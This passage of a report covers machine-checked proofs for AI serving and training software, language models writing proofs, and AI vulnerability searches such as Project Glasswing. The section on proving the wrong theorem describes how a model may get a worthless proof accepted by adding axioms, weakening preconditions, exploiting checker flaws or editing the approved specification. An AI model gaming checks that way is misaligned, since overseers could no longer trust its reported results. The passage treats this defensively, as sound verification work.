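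| Engine and mode | Different batches | Prompt split differently | Text generated or read in | Cache empty or reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
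| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The special modes did much better on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, where vLLM's mode gave matching results every time. A mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since most of these differences may be harmless rounding, but the differences make real contamination harder to find. A fuzzer like GRIEF could treat any difference as a fault if the engine always gave identical results.

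Determinism is a much weaker property than correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition. The definition also doesn't require the engine to answer, so a flaw that stops other users' requests would not violate it.

The trusted computing base is also large, including the Triton compiler, the GPU and the 17,000-line tool that checks the GPU kernels. People have to make sure that what this tool proves matches what Verus assumes. The proof also assumes that values are finite, which Vosti doesn't check at run time. This matters because the engine hides a token by giving it a weight of zero, and in floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity is not zero. An attacker who exploited an unsafe loader elsewhere in the same process could change the engine's memory directly, and the theorem would no longer describe what the engine does.

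Vosti doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, and it runs on only one GPU, which excludes the largest models. It is slower than both production engines in their default modes, partly because it cannot switch to a faster GPU kernel when the load changes. But it finishes simulated agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. Operators who already accept the slowdown from those modes might therefore accept Vosti's, at least for small models.

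*Here is a GIFT* describes a different approach to isolation, a system that tracks where each user's data flows while the engine runs, reportedly with little loss of speed. Such tracking may be easier to add to an existing engine, but it is a runtime defence and works only if its own code is correct.

### Keystone

Keystone, Donaldson's project with collaborators at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to prove functional correctness, meaning that a fast engine with all three optimisations refines F. An engine that returned only zeros would not meet this standard. Donaldson says the project targets inference because businesses, governments and the public now routinely depend on it, and because a failure of isolation between tenants who share a GPU could be very serious.

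How much isolation the theorem provides depends partly on how the team handles rounding. If the specification fixes every bit, an engine that meets it is deterministic, and one user's text cannot affect another's logits. If the specification accepts any answer within a small tolerance, the engine's choice among those answers could depend on another user's data, as in the example of seL4's scheduler. Such a leak would probably be tiny, but the team would need a separate proof to exclude it. The theorem also would not rule out denial of service, another of Donaldson's worries, because F does not include time.

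The money comes from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which published its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May 2026. The call offered £20 million to teams that use AI to build and verify security-critical software, with the AI inference stack as an area of particular interest. It lists properties including the confidentiality and integrity of weights, prompts and outputs, and isolation between tenants. By December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed £22 million in funding for eight projects.

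ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today because of how people build software. If engineers can prove that a program stays within its specification, attackers have no unintended behaviour left to exploit. ARIA limits this argument to attacks that work purely by sending data to running code, which excludes misconfiguration, compromised suppliers, deception of staff and physical side channels. It estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

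Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent red team attacks the result for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing the cycle and choosing the next target. Including a red team is sensible because an attacker may notice a requirement that the specification leaves out. ARIA expects teams of two to four people and allows them up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average, so it is clearly counting on AI to do much of the work. It also requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to check Keystone's theorem statements. AWS has promised to allow the same for its Isolation Engine but has not yet done so.

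Keystone has not yet reported any results. Donaldson's November 2026 account describes the project as recently begun and sets out its plans. ARIA's first projects were due to start on 1 September, and the programme runs until the end of November 2027. Vosti suggests that the caching part of the plan is feasible, since it has a proof for the same three optimisations. Keystone still has to connect the engine to the function the model is supposed to compute, a step that Vosti's developers left out.

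### Training

Neither Vosti nor Keystone covers training, and ARIA does not list the training stack among its areas of particular interest. The reason is not the lack of a specification. A training step is also a defined function. If W is the weights, s the optimiser's state (such as running averages of earlier corrections) and D the next batch of data, then

(W′, s′) = U(W, s, D)

Training is harder in other ways. An error in training enters the weights and affects every later step, whereas a serving engine that miscalculates a token spoils only one answer. Each training step may also involve thousands of chips.

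The machines have to communicate to add up their gradients. Part of the specification is exact. The total must include each machine's contribution once, and every machine must receive the same total. But the value of the total depends on the order of the additions, as it does on a single chip. To extend Vosti to several GPUs, Qin and colleagues would similarly have to preserve the order of additions between chips as well as within them, and track which device holds each request's data. They suggest starting with a fixed arrangement of GPUs. Even a proved communication library would probably have to assume an isolated network, as vLLM does.

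A checkpoint should let a run continue as if it had never stopped, so it must include the weights, the position in the training data, and the state of the optimiser and any random number generators. If one of these is missing, training resumes without an error but follows a different course. A machine may also fail halfway through saving. The xv6 proof is the closest of the OS-kernel results to this problem, because it covers a file system on a computer that can lose power at any moment. But xv6 runs on one computer, while a large checkpoint may consist of pieces saved by many machines, and all the pieces must come from the same step. Loading a checkpoint also carries the risk of unsafe deserialisation.

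Data loading has the simplest specification of the four parts. The software should deliver every selected document the right number of times, in the order the random seed determines, and never deliver an excluded one. None of this involves floating-point numbers. But a proof could not show that the selected documents are harmless. An attacker could plant misleading text on a website that the pipeline is meant to collect without violating the specification.

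A cluster scheduler must start jobs only for people with permission, and must not give a machine to a new job while the previous job's data is still on it. The permission check is easier to verify, because AWS already has a formally verified authorisation engine. But according to Donaldson, the engine's engineers reported that the proofs became more fragile as the code grew, until this delayed deployments.

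Training also increasingly depends on serving software. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, often through a serving engine, and the training software adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were. This adjustment uses the probability the model gave each token. If the serving engine and the training software round differently, they compute different probabilities, and the adjustment is slightly wrong. Qin and colleagues cite work by the vLLM and TorchTitan teams to make the two match bit for bit. The developer DeepSeek has built GPU kernels whose results don't depend on the batch into its training software. Vosti's theorem would not guarantee that the probabilities match, because it compares only runs of one engine in one configuration.

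## How do language models write proofs about software, and how far have they got?

Training and serving stacks are far too large for people to verify the way they verified seL4, a proof that took about 20 person-years. Language models work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Less than three weeks later, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described Google DeepMind agents that had proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messenger. None of this software is specific to AI, but much of the method could carry over to training and serving stacks.

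### Propose, check, revise

People first write, or at least approve, a specification. The model receives the specification, the program and any lemmas it may use, and writes a proof. A proof checker then checks each step and accepts the proof if every step follows. Otherwise, the model receives an error message, usually with the statement it failed to prove, and tries again.

The copy routine shows what a typical round looks like. The routine must copy n bytes and change nothing else in memory apart from its own counter. Suppose the model proposes the loop invariant that the first i bytes of the buffer match the source and nothing else has changed. This is almost right, but it omits the condition that i is at most n. The proof works for each round of the loop and then fails at the end, where the model has to show:

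i ≥ n, and nothing outside the first i bytes has changed
⊢ nothing outside the first n bytes has changed

The symbol ⊢ means that the second line must follow from the first, but it doesn't, because the invariant allows i to be larger than n. The routine is correct, but the proof has a gap. The error message makes the gap fairly easy to see, so the model adds i ≤ n to the invariant. The loop stops only when i is at least n, so i must equal n when it stops, and the second line follows. The checker accepts the proof on the next attempt.

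The failed attempt wasted some computing time but did no other harm. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he wrote, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to retry.

That is true only because the checker is so much more reliable than a human reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves one bad proof in every 1,000, and a model submits 10,000 bad proofs. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bad proof gets through is

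1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

A sound checker would reject every invalid proof. Models can easily make an almost unlimited number of attempts, which helps them find valid proofs when the checker is sound. If the checker is even slightly faulty, this becomes a serious problem, because one of those attempts may be an invalid proof that it accepts.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Kleppmann also wrote that the checker is small and itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to slip an invalid proof past it. People have since become a little more cautious. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model could have exploited a flaw in the proof checker. One defence is to run several checkers written by different people. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant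 of that name, disagreements between two independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

An easier way for a model to get a worthless proof accepted is to prove something other than the intended theorem. It could add the statement it can't prove as an axiom, or change the copy routine's precondition from n ≤ m to n = 0, which makes the theorem true and easy to prove but nearly useless. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because strengthening the precondition is one way to follow an instruction to get rid of the error message.

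Developers therefore have to prevent the agents that write the proofs from changing the approved specification, and reject any proof that adds new assumptions. According to Keles, a tool called Comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. This protects a specification from later changes, but it can't help if the specification was too weak when people approved it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

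Anthropic's security researchers and the company Theorem used existing tests instead of writing hundreds of specifications from scratch. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, continuously fuzzes open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then proved them. For a compiled test program P, the theorem has roughly this form:

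for every input b under 64 MB, P(b) exits normally

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Taken literally, a normal exit also means that the program eventually stops.

Assertions can make such a theorem stronger. A test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. A proof that this assertion never fails would show that compression loses no data for any input within the limit. A test with no assertions yields only the weaker guarantee, so the library may still return wrong results.

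The theorems also cover only the code that the tests can reach. The 239 entry points average about two for each of the 123 libraries, and some libraries have a great many functions.

The proofs are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The OpenNET proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. SF Tensor's proofs about GPU kernels took more than twice as many, but they had to cover many threads and show that the results were correct.

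Keles mentions a total of a billion lines of Rocq, while OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both give 180 million. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, because the total would be about 143 million if each of the 239 entry points became one program with about 600,000 lines of proof.

### Bugs, zlib and a small Python

No valid proof can show that a program never crashes if it sometimes does, so Claude could not finish some proofs until someone fixed the code. According to OpenNET, Claude identified hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Finding such errors is a useful by-product for AI developers too, because their data pipelines parse files from all over the internet and servers that accept images decode whatever strangers upload.

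Claude also went beyond crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the format. This was a good target because the specification already existed in prose and the people who wrote it had no stake in the proof. Someone still had to translate the prose into logic, and a mistake in the translation would weaken the result.

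For another part of the project, Claude generated a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, and a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and OpenNET describes the remaining 850 or so as known edge cases. Like AWS's conformance tests, the comparison checks the formal description that the proof relies on.

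### What these theorems leave out

According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover threads, dynamic linking or abnormal hardware behaviour. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, so the code that runs may not be the code that was verified. Leip quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc.

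That describes AI servers as well. A theorem about a RISC-V program doesn't apply to the x86 version of the same source, because a compiler may translate the source correctly for one and incorrectly for the other. The fixes do carry over, since they are changes to the source. Zellic's proof about a complete x86 program with glibc is a first step towards closing this wide gap. Leip estimates that before its own code starts, a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V.

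In serving, no ordinary prompt comes near the 64 MB size limit, and a gateway could reject anything larger, so the theorem's condition would always hold. The weights file for a 405-billion-parameter model, however, is more than ten thousand times the limit, so a proof of this kind would not cover the code that loads it.

### From a protocol to machine code

DeepMind's agents worked on proving a more demanding property of a smaller program, libsignal. It is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, the rules two devices follow to agree on keys and encrypt their messages. Cryptographers often prove such protocols secure on paper, but a coding mistake can still make an implementation insecure. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect a protocol's guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

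AlphaProof Code splits the job between several components. A specification agent, guided by humans, states in Lean what the code must do. A formal semantics defines what each machine instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit version of Arm. Prover agents then write the proofs on their own. In the last component, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call gatekeeping, the system accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker confirms it against the approved specification.

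The semantics is a long list of precise rules. For an instruction that adds registers x1 and x2 and puts the sum in x0, the rule would be

x0′ = (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴ and pc′ = pc + 4

where the prime marks the value after the instruction and pc is the address of the instruction to execute. Everything else stays the same. Chaining such rules together gives the behaviour of a whole program.

The proofs cover the handshake, which sets up a shared secret that should resist even quantum computers, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during the conversation. The agents proved forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means the conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the two sides have exchanged fresh secrets. The other properties they proved are authentication and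 the secrecy of the handshake.

Cryptographers have two standard ways of stating such properties, and the project used both. A symbolic proof assumes the encryption is unbreakable and shows that an attacker who controls the network never obtains the key. In a computational proof, the attacker is an algorithm with limited computing power, and the proof shows that its chance of success is tiny if certain mathematical problems are hard. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually take more work.

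### 26,000 lines to trust

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which announced the same work, gives a figure of over three million lines, possibly because that figure covers only part of it. By either count, the trusted lines amount to less than 1 per cent of the generated ones.

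Still, there are about three times as many trusted lines as lines of C code verified in the original seL4 proof, and an error in them could undermine every proof that relies on them. Experts would have to do substantial work to review that much logic carefully. The ratio is impressive mainly as a measure of how much work the agents saved.

Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reports that the process took four weeks. The agents therefore averaged more than 200,000 lines a day, about the length of the entire original seL4 proof. Line counts are a poor way to compare different projects, because machine-written proofs tend to be much longer and this one goes down to individual instructions. Still, style alone can't explain a difference this large.

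The proof covers only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it is about a harness, a small program that calls the library, and covers sessions and messages between two people. Group chats, for example, appear to be outside its scope.

DeepMind also tested the method on bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. According to Schock, it put two of them back into an isolated copy of the code, and in both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure.

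This matters because a proof attempt may fail either because the code is wrong or because the model isn't good enough to find the proof. A proof of insecurity shows that the code is wrong. It also helps check the specification, since one that was too weak might have let the faulty version pass. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and DeepMind knew about both in advance.

AI infrastructure depends on protocols of this kind. Before the owner of a model's weights sends a decryption key to a rented machine, the machine has to attest to its software and the two sides have to agree on a secret channel. Secrecy and authentication matter here too. The processor semantics could also be useful, because Amazon's Graviton5 and NVIDIA's Vera are 64-bit Arm processors. However, libsignal is an ordinary application, and a semantics built for applications probably doesn't include the privileged instructions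 that a hypervisor uses to change memory translation tables.

### Proofs about a copy of the code

Much of a serving engine is written in Python, so a complete proof would need to cover the Python interpreter. Andrews and Zhang are trying to make this possible for CPython in *Formalizing CPython* (2026). They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean line by line, test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about it.

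The copying has to be careful. One of CPython's functions works out how many numbers there are in a range such as 0, 3, 6, 9. When the step is positive and the range isn't empty, the formula is

1 + (end − 1 − start) / step

with the division rounded down, so a range from 0 up to but not including 10, in steps of 3, has 1 + 9/3 = 4 members. CPython does this with unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. Whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit. A careless copy would never wrap round, and a proof about it would miss any bug that comes from wrapping. Andrews and Zhang's version therefore imitates C's arithmetic.

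By 9 November the project had 613,318 lines of Lean, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. A function counts as finished only after a second agent has reviewed the work, though if both agents are the same model, they may well overlook the same mistakes. By that date 4,071 functions had passed review, amounting to 16 per cent of CPython and 10 per cent of the interpreter core. The work also led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but with about 55 of the bugs, ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

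All the theorems are about the Lean copy. Only tests connect the copy to the C code, and they could miss a difference that appears on one input in a billion. Anthropic's and DeepMind's proofs don't have this problem because they are about the compiled program itself, but they do depend on a correct model of the processor.

A looser version of the method is already in use on software for AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, discuss his post in *The proof is in the spec*. They think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but they don't think a run that a model carries out alone can yet establish whether the code is correct,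 because the model also chose what to formalise and what to assume. They say that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

The largest of these projects differ in what their proofs are about:

| Program | Lines of proof | What the theorems are about | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6, a teaching OS kernel | 1.6 million, Rocq | RISC-V machine code | correct console output, OS kernel stays intact |
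| 239 fuzz tests, 123 libraries (OpenNET) | 180 million, Rocq | RISC-V machine code | no crash for inputs under 64 MB |
| Signal harness (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | 6.5 million, Lean | 64-bit Arm machine code | secrecy and authentication |
| CPython, 16 per cent (Andrews and Zhang) | 613,318 including the copies, Lean | a tested copy in Lean | varies by function |

### WireGuard and Linux

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint attempt by Galois, a verification company, and Math, Inc., which builds AI provers, to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard. WireGuard is a part of Linux that encrypts traffic between machines, and AI clusters use it. The 1,200 lines carry out the handshake, in which two machines identify each other and agree on keys. Galois notes that WireGuard secures Kubernetes clusters, among many other things. Encryption like this would also help with the unprotected traffic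 that vLLM's developers warn about, though probably not on the fastest links between accelerators.

The attempt has two tracks. Galois uses the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a mature set of tools for proving C programs correct in Rocq. Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean, where the tools for C are newer. Both teams aim to show that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol's specification. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology funds the project, whose goal is to reduce person-years of work to days or weeks. Galois says it will produce either a checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools and models fell short. Such an account would be useful because companies seldom publish their failures.

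The code is 1,200 lines long, about a seventh the length of seL4's, but it runs inside the Linux kernel, where it shares memory with every driver on the machine. It also calls other Linux functions, so the proof has to describe what each of those functions does. Proofs in VST also rely on CompCert's definition of C, whereas people normally compile Linux with GCC or Clang.

### Hardware and benchmarks

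Every one of these proofs assumes that the processor behaves as its formal model describes. AI provers are starting to work on hardware too. Keles mentions that Harmonic, whose prover Aristotle became known for solving competition mathematics, now verifies C programs and hardware designs. Hardware proofs could eventually replace some of the assumptions in software proofs, if both use the same formal model of the processor.

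Benchmarks give a rough idea of how the provers compare. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* lists results for the company's own system, Aleph, and its competitors. On Verina, a set of fairly small programming problems with proofs, Aleph solves 100 per cent and Aristotle 96.8. On 100 tasks from real software projects, Aleph solves 94 per cent, Aristotle 69 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65.

Aristotle's lower score on the second set resembles the drop that VeruSAGE-Bench found on proofs that needed helper lemmas. Real projects have their own definitions and hundreds of lemmas, and a model has to pick the right ones to use. Gemini 3 Pro is well behind Google's current models, so its score is a poor guide to how they would perform.

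Both benchmarks have little room left to measure further progress because scores are already close to 100 per cent. The benchmarks also supply the theorem, and deciding what to prove is a large part of the difficulty in system-level work. Projects such as xv6 and libsignal are therefore better evidence of how far models have got, although each is a single case and experts guided the work.

### Keeping a proof up to date

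A proof applies to one version of a program, and serving engines change constantly. Sometimes a proof breaks because the code now does something different, but it can also break when nothing important has changed. According to the slides from Lean, Leonardo de Moura's earlier tool, the automatic solver Z3, helped catch thousands of defects at Microsoft, but whole-program proofs made with it were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people build step by step.

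Proofs about machine code can break even when the source code hasn't changed, because a new compiler version can move functions to different addresses and use different registers. The program behaves as before, but the old proof describes instructions that the compiler no longer produces.

Language models should make both problems easier to handle. An agent can repair a broken proof the same way it revises a rejected attempt, starting from the first step that the checker reports as failing. If that doesn't work, it can prove everything again. The original proof for the Signal harness took four weeks. Repeating that would be tolerable for a library that changes slowly, but too slow for a serving engine whose developers release new code every few weeks, unless most of the old proof still works after each change.

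Longer proofs also take a computer longer to check, even if nobody ever reads them. At the speed an ordinary laptop checks Amazon's Isabelle proof, 6.5 million lines would take 13 hours and 180 million lines would take 15 days. These are only rough estimates, because Lean and Rocq run at different speeds, and a developer can spread the work over many machines and recheck only what has changed.

Repairing a proof can also lead to proving the wrong thing. When developers add a feature, they often have to change the specification too, as they did when seL4 gained reply capabilities. An agent allowed to edit the specification could make the proof pass again by deleting the property that had become hard to prove. People would have to approve every such edit, so their workload depends on how often the intended behaviour changes, however easy the proofs become to produce.

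### The distance to an OS kernel, a hypervisor or a serving engine

A server's specification has to describe how it handles each request in an unlimited series, and the proof needs an invariant that still holds after every request. "Exits normally" is the wrong property because a server runs for months, unlike a library function, which processes some bytes and stops.

Most server software also runs many tasks at once, and the no-crash proofs don't cover threads. The xv6 proof shows that agents can handle multiple cores, interrupts and devices when experts design the framework. That proof took 102 days, including the time spent building the framework, so verifying a second OS kernel on the same processor should be faster.

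An application's proof can assume that the operating system works correctly. The fuzz-test proofs rely on a model of Linux in which, for instance, memory belongs to the program once Linux has granted it. An OS kernel or hypervisor has to provide the behavior that such proofs assume.

A proof that a serving engine never crashes also doesn't establish isolation, because the engine could still send one customer's text to another. The Signal proofs are closer to the isolation a cloud provider needs, because both limit what an observer can learn. None of these projects covers the GPU kernels that serving engines use.

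Some researchers expect the gap to close quickly. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, published forecasts about three much larger targets for the end of 2027: the compilers Clang and GCC, memory errors in Linux, and a whole chip. He gave each a probability above 80 per cent. The Linux forecast covers only memory errors, so it doesn't require a complete specification. Such a proof would remove a large share of serious vulnerabilities but would not establish isolation between tenants.

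The amount of proof required no longer makes such a forecast absurd. One server might use three million lines of Linux. At xv6's ratio of about 240 lines of proof per line of code, those would need 720 million lines of proof, four times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. But those libraries are separate programs, so agents could work on each one without knowing about the rest, whereas Linux's drivers share memory, and many of the rules for using it are unwritten conventions among the developers. As with XLA, someone would have to write those rules down before agents could attempt the proof, and update them as Linux changes.

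## Does AI bug finding make proof unnecessary?

Nobody has yet proved Linux free of memory errors, but language models can already search its code for them. The models can search software without changing it first, and they don't need a specification to find flaws that make a program crash. If such searches found every serious flaw, developers would have much less reason to write proofs.

### What the searches have found

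Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. The partners include AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, which help maintain much of the software that frontier models run on. By the announcement, the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system.

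*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes two of them. A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, unnoticed for 27 years, let an attacker crash any machine that answered ordinary internet connections. In the Linux kernel, the model found a chain of bugs that gave it full control of the machine. Developers have patched both.

Individual discoveries like these don't show how often the model is wrong, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives better evidence. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of those and found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. The figures do not separate hypervisors or serving engines from other software.

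Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how a well-organised project can use AI bug reports. Firefox is not part of an AI server, but it is a large, heavily tested program. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that only months earlier, AI bug reports were mostly "unwanted slop", easy to produce and slow to check. Mozilla built a system on top of its fuzzing tools in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, so it can discard false alarms before anyone reads them. According to a summary by daily.dev, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases, including 271 found by Mythos Preview, of which 180 were high severity.

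Google has compared Big Sleep, its bug finder based on a language model, with the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day, while Fuzzilli runs continuously. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) examined six months of their reports. Big Sleep filed more reports, 441 against 316, but Fuzzilli filed more that were labelled "vulnerability", 178 against 95. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that had led to no fix, Big Sleep was slightly ahead, with 45 vulnerabilities to 37.

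Only 25 per cent of the vulnerabilities found by the two tools overlapped, though Groß thinks this method underestimates the overlap. In separate experiments, the overlap was about 60 per cent. Even at the higher figure, a search with one tool misses flaws that another would find.

### How large was the jump?

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, the research institute Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

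The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on the search had risen sharply too. Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI, which has its own bug-finding agent, Aardvark, began a similar effort, Project Daybreak. With the same funding, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

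Results from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, support this view. After its developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

Attackers don't need the newest model if older ones can find most of the same flaws. If newer models are much better at turning a known flaw into an attack, defenders have less time to install a patch.

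### Bugs that never cause a crash

A fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a program has gone wrong. The simplest is to check for crashes. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, but it usually doesn't crash the program or corrupt memory, so the fuzzer doesn't detect it. For instance, the eBPF verifier in Linux can approve an unsafe program and still finish normally.

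In its December 2026 study, Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests those guesses. In an informal correctness proof, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules and looks for steps in the argument that fail. Fuzzing uses checks that the model has written. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values so that a solver can work out which inputs would break a rule.

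The test set contained 21 known bugs: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png and four from two compression libraries. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched code and had to supply an input that made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code broke.

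| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The symbolic execution score overstates the engine's contribution, because the model found all 13 bugs by reading the code and the engine confirmed only two of them.

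The difference between the columns weakens the claim that bug finding needs no specification. Each rule is a small piece of a specification, and supplying it raised the score for informal proofs from 8 to 21. Without it, the model had to infer what the code was supposed to do, and even the best method missed almost half the bugs. Writing down a system's rules therefore helps people find bugs as well as prove there are none.

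Newer models infer the rules much better. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since Antipov notes that newer models remember some of the old bugs. The set of bugs is also small, and 17 of them come from two projects.

The models found 316 further bugs in old versions of the software they examined. Of these, 127 were previously unknown, so memory can't explain them. Two other discoveries affect AI infrastructure more directly. One was a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for a component that checks a chip's firmware. The developers have fixed the flaw, which could have let an attacker swap the firmware after the check but before it loaded. The other was several dozen cases where the Rust compiler accepts programs that break the language's safety rules. Verus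 proofs, such as the one for the Vosti serving engine, partly rely on those rules, so a compiler flaw of this kind could in principle undermine the proofs.

### How many flaws remain?

Optimists hope that repeated searches will eventually exhaust the flaws in a program. A small calculation shows when this could work. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and each search leads developers to fix a share f of the flaws present. New code then adds a more flaws before the next search. If R flaws remain after one search, the number remaining after the next is

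R′ = (1 − f)(R + a)

The table uses made-up numbers. Each search finds 60 per cent of the flaws. In the first two columns, developers fix every flaw found, so f is 0.6. In the last column, they fix only a quarter of those found, so f is 0.15.

| Flaws left after | No new flaws | 30 new flaws between searches | 30 new flaws, a quarter of findings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 search | 400 | 400 | 850 |
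| 2 searches | 160 | 172 | 748 |
| 3 searches | 64 | 81 | 661 |
| 5 searches | 10 | 30 | 525 |
| 10 searches | 0.1 | 20 | 328 |

If the code never changes, repeated searches remove nearly all the flaws. If new code keeps adding flaws, the number remaining after each search settles at a(1 − f)/f, which is 20 in the second column and 170 in the third. An attacker who ran the same search when 20 flaws remained could expect to find 12 of them, and may need only one for an attack.

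A small component that rarely changes could come close to the first column. Linux and the popular serving engines change far too often for that. Google searches Chrome daily with both kinds of tool, yet CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* lists 204 fixes for it in one round of updates in November 2026.

The assumption that every search finds the same share is also generous, because searches probably find the easiest flaws first. If the model can't recognise 50 of the original 1,000, those 50 will survive any number of searches. Developers would see the reports stop and might think the program was clean. Donaldson makes a related point about fuzzing, where the number of bugs found depends on how many earlier campaigns have removed as well as on how good the method is. The meagre results from curl may therefore mean that the library has few flaws left, or only that AI scanners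 tend to miss the same ones.

A proof settles this question for the property it covers, as long as its assumptions hold. In seL4, for example, all known functional defects have been outside the verified code.

### Attackers can search too

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay that argues for much more spending on proofs, repeats a story from the trade in undisclosed vulnerabilities. When one group finds a flaw, a dozen others reportedly find it within a day or two, using the same models. The story is third-hand but plausible, and it partly supports the case for searching. If everyone finds the same flaws, the defender's main problem is speed, because searching first and patching quickly removes most of what attackers would have found.

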